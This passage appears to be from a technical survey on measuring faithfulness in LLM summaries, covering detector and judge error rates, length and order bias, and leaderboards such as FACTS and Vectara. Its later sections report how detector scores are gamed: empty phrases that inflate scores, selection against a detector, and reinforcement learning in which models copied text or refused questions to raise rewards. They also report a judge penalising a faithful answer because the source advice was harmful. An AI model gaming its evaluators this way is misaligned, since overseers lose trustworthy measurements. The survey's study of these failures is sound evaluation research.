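If two models each made one error per 50 claims, but one wrote five-claim summaries and the other wrote 20-claim summaries, their published rates would be 21% and 61%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would not fix this if the evaluator had measured the detector's error rates on short summaries. It would change the 61% to 67%, which is twice the true rate.

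False alarms increase with length faster for some judges than for others. When Kochelka and colleagues had models turn lists of facts into sentences, Kimi K3 gave gpt-oss-120b's outputs an average of 4.95 out of 5 for a single fact and 4.96 for lists of four or more. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview also averaged 4.95 for a single fact, but only 4.66 for the longer lists. Both judges scored the same sentences, and Kimi K3's scores agreed much better with human ratings, so most of DeepSeek's drop probably comes from false alarms.

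The prompt can make this worse. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". That rule is cautious for one sentence, but a 20-sentence summary gives the judge 20 chances to be in doubt. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared a single yes-or-no question about a summary with a prompt to list every error, where any listed error meant the summary was counted as unfaithful. The listing prompt caught more unfaithful summaries, but a smaller share of its flags were correct.

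Real errors are not independent, which changes the figures in both directions. At a 2% error rate per claim, 20-claim summaries average 0.4 errors each. If errors cluster so that each unfaithful summary has two, as in the data from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, only 20% of the summaries are unfaithful, compared with 33% if errors were independent. But errors can also become more frequent as a summary goes on. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that the last part of a summary was the least faithful for nearly all the models and datasets it tested, and that the decline was steeper in long summaries.

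### A rate per summary or a rate per claim

A rate per claim is fairer for comparing models that write at different lengths. Suppose 10% of Model A's summaries are unfaithful, with five claims in each, and 20% of Model B's are, with 12 claims in each. If F is the share of unfaithful summaries and errors are independent, the error rate per claim is

r = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

This gives 2.1% for A and 1.8% for B. Model B looks twice as bad per summary and slightly better per claim.

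A model can also lower its rate of unfaithfulness per summary by leaving things out. A summary that gives only the date of the hip operation is very likely to be faithful, but it omits the instruction about warfarin. A leaderboard that publishes only rates per summary would favour a model that wrote like this.

Rates per claim are also flawed because they depend on how a program splits sentences into claims. A finer split produces more claims and usually a lower rate. Trivial claims lower the rate without helping the reader. If errors do become more common towards the end of long summaries, dividing by the number of claims does not completely remove the effect of length.

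For a nurse who will act on everything in a summary, the rate per summary is still the relevant one, because one reversed instruction is dangerous whether it comes with 4 correct claims or 19. The best solution is probably to publish the rates per summary and per claim, along with the average number of claims, and to use the same program to split every model's summaries into claims. Vectara's length limit helps, but a model can still write far less than the limit allows.

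### Longer summaries win comparisons of overall quality

Length has the opposite effect when a judge picks the better of two summaries overall. Zarei and colleagues first had four judges compare the models' original drafts, without controlling for length. The longer draft won 74% of the pairs that had a clear winner. Winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers, roughly one extra claim.

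This does not prove that the judges were biased towards length, because an extra sentence may contain something useful, and the models that wrote more may also have written better. To reduce the effect of length, Zarei and colleagues set a target of one tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and gave the model the count, the target and the difference, and the model rewrote the draft until it was within 10% of the target. Simply asking for a length did not work well. GLM-4.5-Air's first draft was in the permitted range for only 7% of articles, and GPT-OSS-120B's for 60%.

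With lengths fixed, the average length gap between the winning and losing summaries shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time. So either length itself or the content of the extra words had determined the result of many earlier comparisons.

The remaining verdicts often depended on the order of the two summaries. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the result for between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them declare a tie and having them reflect on each criterion before choosing reduced inconsistencies between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

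Adding a sixth claim to a five-claim summary makes it more likely to win a comparison on overall quality. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, the addition also raises the chance that the summary is unfaithful from 9.6% to 11.4%. A developer who trains a model on such comparisons may therefore raise its hallucination rate without making it less accurate per claim.

### Corrections compared with harmless rewrites

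Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether correcting an error raises a detector's score and whether rewording alone leaves it about the same. They used summaries that annotators had found unfaithful and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT model edit the summaries in eight ways that should neither fix nor add errors, including paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences and replacing common words with synonyms.

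QuestEval, which compares answers to questions, did not score the corrected summaries meaningfully higher. Neither did SummaC, although harmless rewrites did change its scores. AlignScore and UniEval, a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, responded to corrections but were also overly sensitive to rewrites. For some detectors, the rewrites changed the score more than the corrections did. (One of the eight edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source, which raised most detectors' scores.)

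MiniCheck was steadier, but its score often dropped when a rewrite used a negative to express the same thing, as in changing "The patient should stop taking warfarin" to "The patient should not keep taking warfarin". UniEval had the same problem. This could matter for medical summaries, which contain many negative findings. If one model writes "no sign of infection" and another writes "free of infection", they could get different scores for the same claim.

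GPT-4o-mini, the only LLM judge in the test, did best. It consistently scored the corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless rewrites. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4 did the rewriting, but the appendix lists GPT-4o-mini. If the appendix is right, the judge was scoring its own wording, which may be easier for it to assess, so the result may slightly overstate its performance.

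Judges' scores vary between identical runs, so a single pair of scores, one for each wording, can't show how much of the difference the wording caused. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on 540 outputs, 9% of Kimi K3's scores and 11% of DeepSeek's changed. An experiment on wording needs a repeat run with the same prompt for comparison.

### Six detectors on long documents

Mujahid and colleagues repeated the rewriting experiment on long documents. They used 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, 260 summaries of science fiction stories, and 100 long answers based on several computer science papers. The sources averaged between about 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, shortening it, adding equivalent negations,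 and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

Six detectors then scored every version: MiniCheck, AlignScore, UniEval, both versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source. Most received only the passages that a search had found for each summary sentence. The table gives the average scores for the court judgments.

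| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

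MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed after any edit except negation. AlignScore's average score fell by more than a quarter after paraphrasing, enough to move it from just above a cutoff of 0.5 to well below it. Simplifying the sentences raised the score from SummaC's simpler version by almost a quarter, so a comparison of two models using that detector might rate the one with the plainer style as more faithful.

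Averages like these can hide instability. If rewording raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average doesn't move, but many verdicts change. Mujahid and colleagues therefore also measured the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

Δ = [ |new score₁ − old score₁| + … + |new score_N − old score_N| ] ÷ N

By this measure, scores were least stable for the court judgments and most stable for the scientific answers. The researchers suggest that legal summaries depend on precise terms and logical structure, while several scientific papers may repeat the same evidence, so a detector has more than one chance to match a reworded claim.

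The scores were also low to begin with. AlignScore gave expert writers' summaries of the science fiction stories an average of 0.18, and MiniCheck gave them 0.56. The experts may have made mistakes, but surely not enough to explain an average of 0.18. A cutoff chosen for short news articles would reject many good summaries of long stories.

Part of the problem is that the detectors were given too little of the source. Mujahid and colleagues varied how many neighbouring sentences they included on each side of every passage the search found. The next table gives the average scores of the original summaries with no neighbours and with two on each side.

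| Detector | Court judgments | Stories | Scientific answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

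Adding two sentences on each side of the passage nearly doubled AlignScore's average for court judgments. SummaC's scores hardly changed, which makes sense because it compares individual sentences or short blocks. MiniCheck apparently received whole documents in the rewriting tests, which would explain why its average for the original court summaries was 0.84 there and only 0.60 with the wider passages.

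An evaluator can therefore raise every model's score by changing a search setting. The higher scores are probably closer to the truth, since people wrote these summaries, but the experiment had no human faithfulness labels to confirm this. A wider window might also raise the scores of unfaithful summaries.

Finally, the researchers examined claims that resemble many parts of the source. For each summary sentence s, they averaged its similarity to all n sentences of the document:

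Sim(s) = [ cos(s, d₁) + cos(s, d₂) + … + cos(s, dₙ) ] ÷ n

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent two sentences. A specific claim, such as the date of a hearing, gets a low value because it resembles few source sentences, while a broad claim, such as "the authorities repeatedly failed to protect the applicant", gets a high one.

Detector scores fell as similarity rose, more for court judgments than for stories. AlignScore and BARTScore fell most sharply. Scores likely fell because no single passage fully supports a broad claim. For the scientific answers, many detectors gave broad claims higher scores, perhaps because several papers made the same claim.

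There are no human labels to check the lower scores against, so some of them could be correct. Broad claims are harder to write accurately and may contain more errors. But if the detectors are wrong, they give lower scores to a model that condenses a whole judgment into a few general sentences, which many readers want from a summary, and higher scores to one that copies out isolated details.

### Whether the rewrites kept their meaning

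All of this assumes that the GPT models changed only the wording. If they also introduced errors, a lower score was correct. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some examples by hand. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to estimate how many sentences in each rewritten summary contradicted the original.

The objection is weak for six of the seven edits. Their contradiction rates were at most 5.2%, and the rate for paraphrased court summaries was 0.4%, too low to explain AlignScore's drop from 0.52 to 0.38. The check would have missed new details that contradicted nothing, but MiniCheck and UniEval scored the same paraphrases slightly higher than the originals. If GPT-4o had added many unsupported details, those scores should have fallen too.

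The objection is strong for negation. The entailment model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences. Mujahid and colleagues argue that this is expected, because a summary can keep its overall meaning while individual sentences appear to contradict the original. But their published example contains plain reversals. The original says that a type of neural network learns from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite says that it does not.

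A rough calculation suggests that MiniCheck and UniEval may have been mostly right. Suppose a detector gives zero to every sentence that contradicts the original and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table compares the resulting average with the one Mujahid and colleagues measured.

| Documents | Contradicting sentences | MiniCheck: expected | MiniCheck: measured | UniEval: expected | UniEval: measured |
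|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 56% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Stories | 68% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Scientific answers | 54% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The measured scores are close to the expected ones or above them, so there is no sign that either detector scored too low. AlignScore's average for the stories rose slightly after negation, from 0.18 to 0.20. If two thirds of the negated sentences contradicted the originals, this steady score means that AlignScore missed nearly all of the contradictions.

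The entailment model may also have made mistakes, and negation is a likely cause. So this experiment can't establish whether detectors mishandle negated rewrites that keep the original meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace found the same weakness in MiniCheck and UniEval, and they give at least one example where the rewrite does seem to keep the meaning. But they used a similar prompt and probably had some of the same faulty rewrites. Answering the question would require negated summaries that people had written or checked.

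Developers can train a detector to be less sensitive to wording. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained to give a text and its paraphrase the same verdict. The paraphrases came from translating text into another language and back. Translation can also change the meaning, so the method adds a constraint meant to preserve the correct label. The method improved F1 on 11 datasets and did not slow the detector down.

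### When the source contradicts what the judge has learned

A faithfulness test requires an LLM judge to set aside what it learned about the world in training. Suppose the surgeon had told the patient to stop taking warfarin ten days before her operation, when the usual advice is about five. A summary that gave five days would be unfaithful, but it would agree with most of what the judge had learned about warfarin.

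Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on conflicts of this kind. They used claims from Wikipedia, each paired with a false version and a document altered to support that false version. The judge scored one supported and one unsupported summary against each document.

| Document | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | False | 0.2% |
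| Altered | False | True | 3.1% |

The judge also separated supported from unsupported summaries less clearly when the document was altered. The 3.1% counts only cases where the unsupported summary got the higher score. A pass-or-fail judge makes a mistake whenever the unsupported summary scores above the cutoff, even if the supported one scores higher, so its error rate could be much higher than 3.1%.

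The same problem occurs when a summary of an ordinary source adds a true fact. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that each of four LLM judges had missed. For all four, the most common kind was a correct fact that the source did not contain. In one example, the source mentions a spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly identifies the asteroid as Ryugu.

To test whether these errors were missed because the facts were true, they had annotators replace the facts with similar but false ones, such as a different British city in place of London. After the change, 88.1% of the errors were detected. A second attempt might have caught a few of them anyway, since the experiment began with errors that a judge had missed, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 88%.

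A judge that misses true additions more often than false ones partly measures how much the summarising model knows. Suppose two models each add a claim that isn't in the source to 10% of their summaries, so they are equally unfaithful by the strict definition. The first model's additions are true 90% of the time and the second's 50%. If the judge catches 90% of false additions but only 30% of true ones, it will flag 3.6% of the first model's summaries and 6% of the second's.

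True additions like the explanation of warfarin in Summary C do little harm, so some evaluators would be happy with that result. But the habit of adding facts from memory can be harmful elsewhere. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), on systems that answer questions from supplied documents, points out that a model's memory of public facts is often correct, so accuracy scores can't be used to tell when it has ignored the documents. When its memory is wrong, the same behaviour leads it to state a falsehood confidently.

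How often this affects a published rate depends on how many errors are additions. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements from the summaries of stronger models. Of these, 83% misrepresented the source and 17% added an outside fact, with most of the additions coming from one small model. The study's method had already identified all 100 statements as hallucinations, so if it also tended to miss true additions, 17% is too low.

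The risk is greatest when a source departs from common knowledge. For example, a patient's treatment may be an exception to the usual guidelines, a news report may describe events that happened after the judge was trained, or a novel may have its own version of history. The risk is lower for private details, such as the date of an operation, because a judge has no prior knowledge of them.

Prior knowledge can also make a judge reject a faithful text. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. A model's answer repeated the advice accurately, but GPT-4o marked it as incorrect, partly because the advice could be harmful, even though its task was to check the answer against the passage. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.79 (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.90 between the annotators. A leaderboard scored by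 such a judge would penalise models for accurately reporting bad advice in the source documents.

### Whether newer judges still do this

The largest test of newer judges used short answers to questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false one. A judge that follows instructions should accept an answer that matches the false reference and reject the true answer.

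These are the results for school science questions, with another answer of the same type, chosen at random, as the false reference.

| Judge | Accepted answers that matched the false reference | Rejected true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 92% |

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on these questions fell by 48.7 points when the references were false, while GPT-5's largest drop on any of the four datasets was 2.8 points. The older judges' main mistake was to reject answers that matched the reference, which would be a false alarm in a test of summaries. GPT-5 almost never made this mistake, but it accepted 8% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B accepted a quarter of them.

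Random replacements can be absurd, such as naming an actor as Mowgli's enemy in *The Jungle Book*. With plausible false answers, GPT-4o's drop on the science questions was 22 points. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop for random answers from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Prompting it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66.2 points, because it generated arguments against the reference.

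Sun and colleagues are less optimistic about newer models, and suggest that judges from GPT-5.2's generation could have the same bias or a stronger one. When GPT-5.2 had to answer questions using only a supplied passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted what the model had learned. But they tested GPT-5.2 only on answering questions, and comparing an answer with a reference may be easier.

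Among the judges from 2026, Kimi K3 still shows a mild version of the effect, scoring outputs more generously when the facts are true. Kochelka and colleagues included lists of true facts and lists made false by swapping names, places or dates. On the outputs that people had also rated, Kimi K3's scores on a 1-to-5 scale were 0.35 points above the human ratings for true facts and 0.16 above them for false ones, a difference of about 0.19 points.

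That difference is larger than the effect the study set out to measure. In Kimi K3's scores, models were only 0.05 points less faithful to false facts than to true ones, and the judge's leniency could account for all of that gap. In DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores for the same outputs, the gap was 0.18 points. Someone who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the models clearly tended to resist false facts, when much of that apparent tendency may have come from the judge.

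Newer judges therefore seem to follow the source better than GPT-4o did, though not perfectly. None of these studies repeats the altered-document test with a 2026 model as the judge. An evaluator could easily do so by changing a few doses, dates or names in the source documents and checking whether the judge rejects summaries that give the original values.

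## Whether scores can be raised without more faithful summaries

Researchers have deliberately raised several detectors' scores by adding a few empty words to a summary, without making it more faithful. A developer can also inflate scores by accident, by training a model on a detector's scores or using them to choose among the model's outputs. Much less is known about whether anyone has improved their rank on a public leaderboard in either way.

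### Adding empty phrases to a summary

Ramprasad and Wallace searched for wording that raises scores regardless of the source. For each detector, they listed the word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries. "The document" and "document discusses" were near the top, so they used "the document discusses" as one test phrase. The other was a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. The exact wording varied slightly between detectors.

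Neither phrase contains any information from the source. Yet when each was submitted alone in place of a summary, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored the phrases more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries. Adding the phrases to the end of real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. This gain was often larger than the score gap between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by small models such as Llama-7B.

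In one example, chosen because it was striking, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4. Adding a sentence asserting agreement after the claim raised the score to 0.76. AlignScore normally averages its sentence scores, so even a perfect score for the added sentence would bring the average to only 0.67. The addition must therefore have raised the claim's own score, perhaps because the classifier read the two sentences together.

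Adding unrelated sentences copied from the source had a similar effect on most detectors, and averaging is a likely cause here. In the earlier SummaC example, the dangerous Summary B scored 0.04. If its writer added "She takes warfarin every evening", copied from the note, and that sentence scored 0.98, the average would be 0.51. The summary would then pass at a cutoff of 0.5 with the reversed instruction still in it. Adding copied sentences doesn't work on a detector that fails a summary for any unsupported claim.

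The scores from the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, barely changed. That is encouraging for leaderboards that use prompted judges, but Ramprasad and Wallace chose their phrases from word counts pooled across detectors and did not search for text that would raise this judge's scores in particular.

One objection is that no summarising model writes like this, so these tests use text the detectors were never meant to handle. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present detectors as suitable for any document and any summary. The objection is partly valid for a developer who only wants to measure an ordinary model, at least for the stray fragments. It is weaker for the copied sentences, which are common in real summaries. It fails once a developer trains a model on the detector's score, because training favours any text that scores well, however odd.

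### Letting a detector choose the summary

The simplest way to optimise against a detector is to have a model write several summaries of each document and keep one that passes. Suppose 20% of the model's summaries are unfaithful, and the detector has the same error rates as Gemini 2.5 Flash had as a FACTS judge, so it flags 48.5% of unfaithful summaries and passes 83.3% of faithful ones. The developer publishes the first summary that passes, or the last one if none does. If all errors are independent, the results are as follows.

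| Summaries written per document | Rate according to the detector | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 16 | almost 0% | 13% |

Out of 1,000 summaries, the detector passes about 667 faithful and 103 unfaithful ones, so 13% of the summaries it passes are unfaithful, however many it has to choose from. The developer has made a real improvement, but anyone relying on the detector's rate would think the problem was gone. A second detector with the same error rates, but with mistakes unrelated to the first one's, would flag 21% of the published summaries. In practice both rates would fall less than the table shows, because a model often repeats an error when it summarises the same document again.

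Selection can also make summaries worse. Suppose 5% of the model's summaries contain almost no information, and the detector always gives those its highest score. If the developer generates 16 summaries of each document and publishes the highest-scoring one, 56% of the published summaries will contain almost no information.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested a program that selected one of 16 summaries of each news article. A quarter of a summary's score came from a detector that compared it with the article. The rest came from its agreement with 64 other summaries by the same model, on the theory that a random error will not appear in most of them. In one setup, selecting with FENICE as the detector raised the average score on FIZZ, a detector not used in the selection, from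 39 to 52.

Human raters found little difference in factuality. Three raters per article scored summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 5. The ordinary summaries averaged 4.79, and three versions of the selection method averaged 4.74, 4.77 and 4.87. This is only weak evidence that the automatic gains were false, because scores so close to 5 leave little room for improvement. The rated summaries also came from a different setup than the one with the largest automatic gains, so people never checked those gains. In the setup they rated, selection with FENICE had slightly lowered the FIZZ score, from 68 to 66.

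### Training a model on a detector's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an output, a reward function scores it, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment model as the reward for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They also penalised the summariser for drifting away from its original behaviour:

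reward = (1 − α) × log P(source entails summary) − α × drift

Here drift is the log of the ratio of the summary's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original one. A low α lets the summariser change more. The table compares the original model with two trained versions, which also differed in how randomly they chose words. Three people judged each of 100 summaries per model.

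| | Before training | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector passed | 64% | 95% | 83% |
| People found fully supported | 27% | 57% | 39% |
| People found the important information | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Share of tokens that also appear in the source | 69% | 75% | 72% |

With α at 0.1, the detector's pass rate rose by 31 points and the human raters' pass rate by 29, so the gain was real. The summaries became shorter and used more of the source's words, but raters found the important information in them more often, so the model had not raised its score simply by leaving that information out.

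But the detector flagged only 5% of the trained model's summaries as hallucinated, while people, who were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation, rejected 43%. Before training, the detector flagged 36% and people rejected 73%, so it caught at most half of the unfaithful summaries. After training, it caught at most one in eight. Training seems to have removed many of the errors that the detector could find and left many of the others. Using the detector's sensitivity from before training to correct the rate afterwards would therefore have given the wrong answer.

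In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tried to avoid relying on one flawed detector. They generated pairs of similar summaries and scored each summary with SummaC and with a measure of its similarity to the source. They kept only the pairs where both measures scored the same summary higher, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring summary in each pair.

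AlignScore, which was not used in training, also gave the models higher scores after training. On BBC articles, the score for BART, a small model from before ChatGPT, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 out of 100, while the score for a newer Llama model rose only from 86.1 to 88.7. No human readers checked these gains. AlignScore is also doubtful as an independent check, because it shares much of SummaC's design and both wrongly gave high scores to the same empty phrases.

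The models seemed to have become more cautious. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries for overall quality and preferred those from before this training in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. In its explanations, it described the preferred summaries as more detailed. Ye and colleagues consider some of that detail unnecessary and describe a trade-off between style and factual consistency. Omitting a detail avoids the risk of getting it wrong, but without human judgements it is unclear whether the summaries left out anything readers needed.

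### When the reward pays for copying

The clearest recent case of a reward going wrong comes from question answering rather than summarization. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the largest MiniCheck model accepted. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight.

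The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. "Copied" is the share of words that fall in runs of five or more words matching the passages exactly. An "empty" sentence is one that MiniCheck would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the expected short answers appeared in the response.

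| Training | Reward | Copied | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Reward only | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| Reward and a penalty for drift | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| Reward and a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

When trained on the reward alone, the model nearly reached a perfect score by giving 14-word answers made up mostly of copied text. Penalising drift stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. Penalising copying made the model refuse most questions. Under each penalty, refusing replaced the extra copying as an easy way to raise the score.

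Copying pays because copied sentences are safer. Let ρ be the share of sentences that a model copies, s_c the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself. Then

reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

On the human-labelled responses in RAGTruth, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, a model that went from copying 40% of its sentences to copying 75% would raise its score from 91.9% to 95.5%, even though the sentences it wrote itself were no more reliable.

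Copying source sentences differs from fooling a detector with an empty phrase, because a copied sentence is usually faithful and MiniCheck is right to accept it. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model can restate a source accurately in its own words. For some uses, such as quoting a contract, copying may be what the reader wants. But a summary of a long patient record has to condense and combine passages, and a high score from copying is little evidence of how well a model does that.

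Pham and colleagues propose a reward that credits a sentence only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. They also reinforce each sentence separately, so a copied sentence is not reinforced for being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

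Human annotators confirmed part of this result. On 250 questions, they found 24.8% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, with the rest tied. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and the copying test doesn't catch close paraphrases. The new reward also made models refuse less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

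*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which studies whether answers are true in the world, notes that training for precision tends to produce shorter and less detailed responses. It adds that a response can be detailed and accurate but have little to do with the question. Rewarding both precision and detail could therefore still produce answers full of irrelevant facts.

### Evasive answers and the FACTS filter

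Jacovi and colleagues give an example of an evasive answer. A user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's financial report supports that sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons.

The FACTS filter counts such "ineligible" responses as failures. In the first version, a response was ineligible only if all three judges agreed. The prompts that did best in testing included the request and the response but not the document, so the judges couldn't check which details the response had left out.

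Jacovi and colleagues tested these judges on 450 human-labelled responses but don't state which class counts as positive in their error rates. The rates imply 150 positives and 300 negatives. In their test of faithfulness, "positive" meant a good response. If it meant "eligible" here, the three judges would have agreed to reject at least 224 of the 450 responses, which is hard to reconcile with the filter's small effect on the leaderboard. "Positive" almost certainly means "ineligible", which gives the following counts.

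| Judge | Ineligible responses caught (of 150) | Eligible responses wrongly rejected (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 (37%) | 49 (16%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 (26%) | 37 (12%) |
| GPT-4o | 29 (19%) | 16 (5%) |

The judges missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible responses. Because all three had to agree to reject a response, the filter could catch at most 19% of the ineligible ones, the share GPT-4o caught. The same rule kept wrongful rejections at or below 5%. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on faithfulness.

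They report that the filter lowered scores by 1% to 5%. Averaged over all three judges, the drop ranged from 0.4 points for o1-preview to 2.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which fell from first place to second. These small drops don't show that evasive answers were rare. If the filter caught 19% of a model's evasive responses, and those made up 2% of all its responses, then about 10% of its responses were evasive. But false alarms alone could also cause a 2% drop.

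The second version keeps the filter but uses its two newer judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports how well the judges detect unfaithful responses but not how well they detect evasive ones.

Vectara publishes answer rates and average summary lengths, so a reader could spot a model that refused often or wrote very little. These figures are less useful for detecting vague summaries. For example, "The passage explains how an electronic device chooses its boot mode" would be a faithful summary of one of Vectara's technical articles and would count as an answer, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from it.

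### Whether anyone has gamed a leaderboard

The studies and leaderboard reports discussed here show that a developer could game a faithfulness leaderboard, but none documents a developer doing so. In notes on the older leaderboard, Vectara acknowledged that a model that only copied text from the article would have a hallucination rate of zero, since its summaries would be faithful by definition. Summaries are now limited to a fifth of the article's length, so a model can't copy the whole article, but it could still copy the opening paragraphs.

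The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A developer could train on MiniCheck or the free version of HHEM in an honest attempt to reduce hallucinations, and its model might then rise on a leaderboard partly by copying more. Outsiders would see only the better score. They would need the summaries, or at least figures for copying and coverage, to find out why it had improved.

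### Private test sets and new judges

Developers can't train on the private half of FACTS. Comparing a model's scores on the two halves is also a way to check whether they trained it on the public cases, because such a model should do better on those than on the private ones.

When FACTS launched in December 2024, eight of the nine models had public and private scores within 2.5 points of each other, averaged over the three judges and before the filter. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 6.0 points higher on the public half, although Anthropic could hardly have trained it on cases that Google had not yet released. A gap of a few points would therefore be weak evidence that a model had been trained on the public cases. The main results for the second version combine the two halves, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

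Keeping the test documents private gives less protection when anyone can use the judge. FACTS uses commercially available models as judges, and Jacovi and colleagues published the prompts for the first version. A developer could run nearly the same judge on other documents, train a model on its verdicts, and expect a higher score on the private cases too. Keeping the judge or its prompt secret would make this harder, but outsiders could not then test the judge for errors and bias.

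Changing the judge removes the benefit of tricks that worked only on the old one. Google DeepMind replaced all three judges in the second version of FACTS. Vectara has added FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues say they developed because existing detectors had limitations, not because anyone had gamed them. But a new judge wouldn't remove the advantage of copying or vagueness, because any accurate judge of faithfulness will pass a copied or vague summary. Changing the judge also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones, unless the operator runs both judges on the same summaries for a while.

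### Scoring coverage as well as faithfulness

Coverage is the share of the important information in a source that a summary includes. Measuring it lets a test penalize summaries that avoid errors by leaving out important information. Google DeepMind does something similar in FACTS Multimodal, a test in the same suite that asks questions about images. For each question, people list the relevant facts and mark some as essential. A response counts as accurate only if a judge finds that it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the listed facts, the image or common knowledge.

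| Model | No contradiction | Coverage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |

GPT-5 mini contradicted the facts least often of the 15 models tested, but it came fifth when responses also had to cover the essentials.

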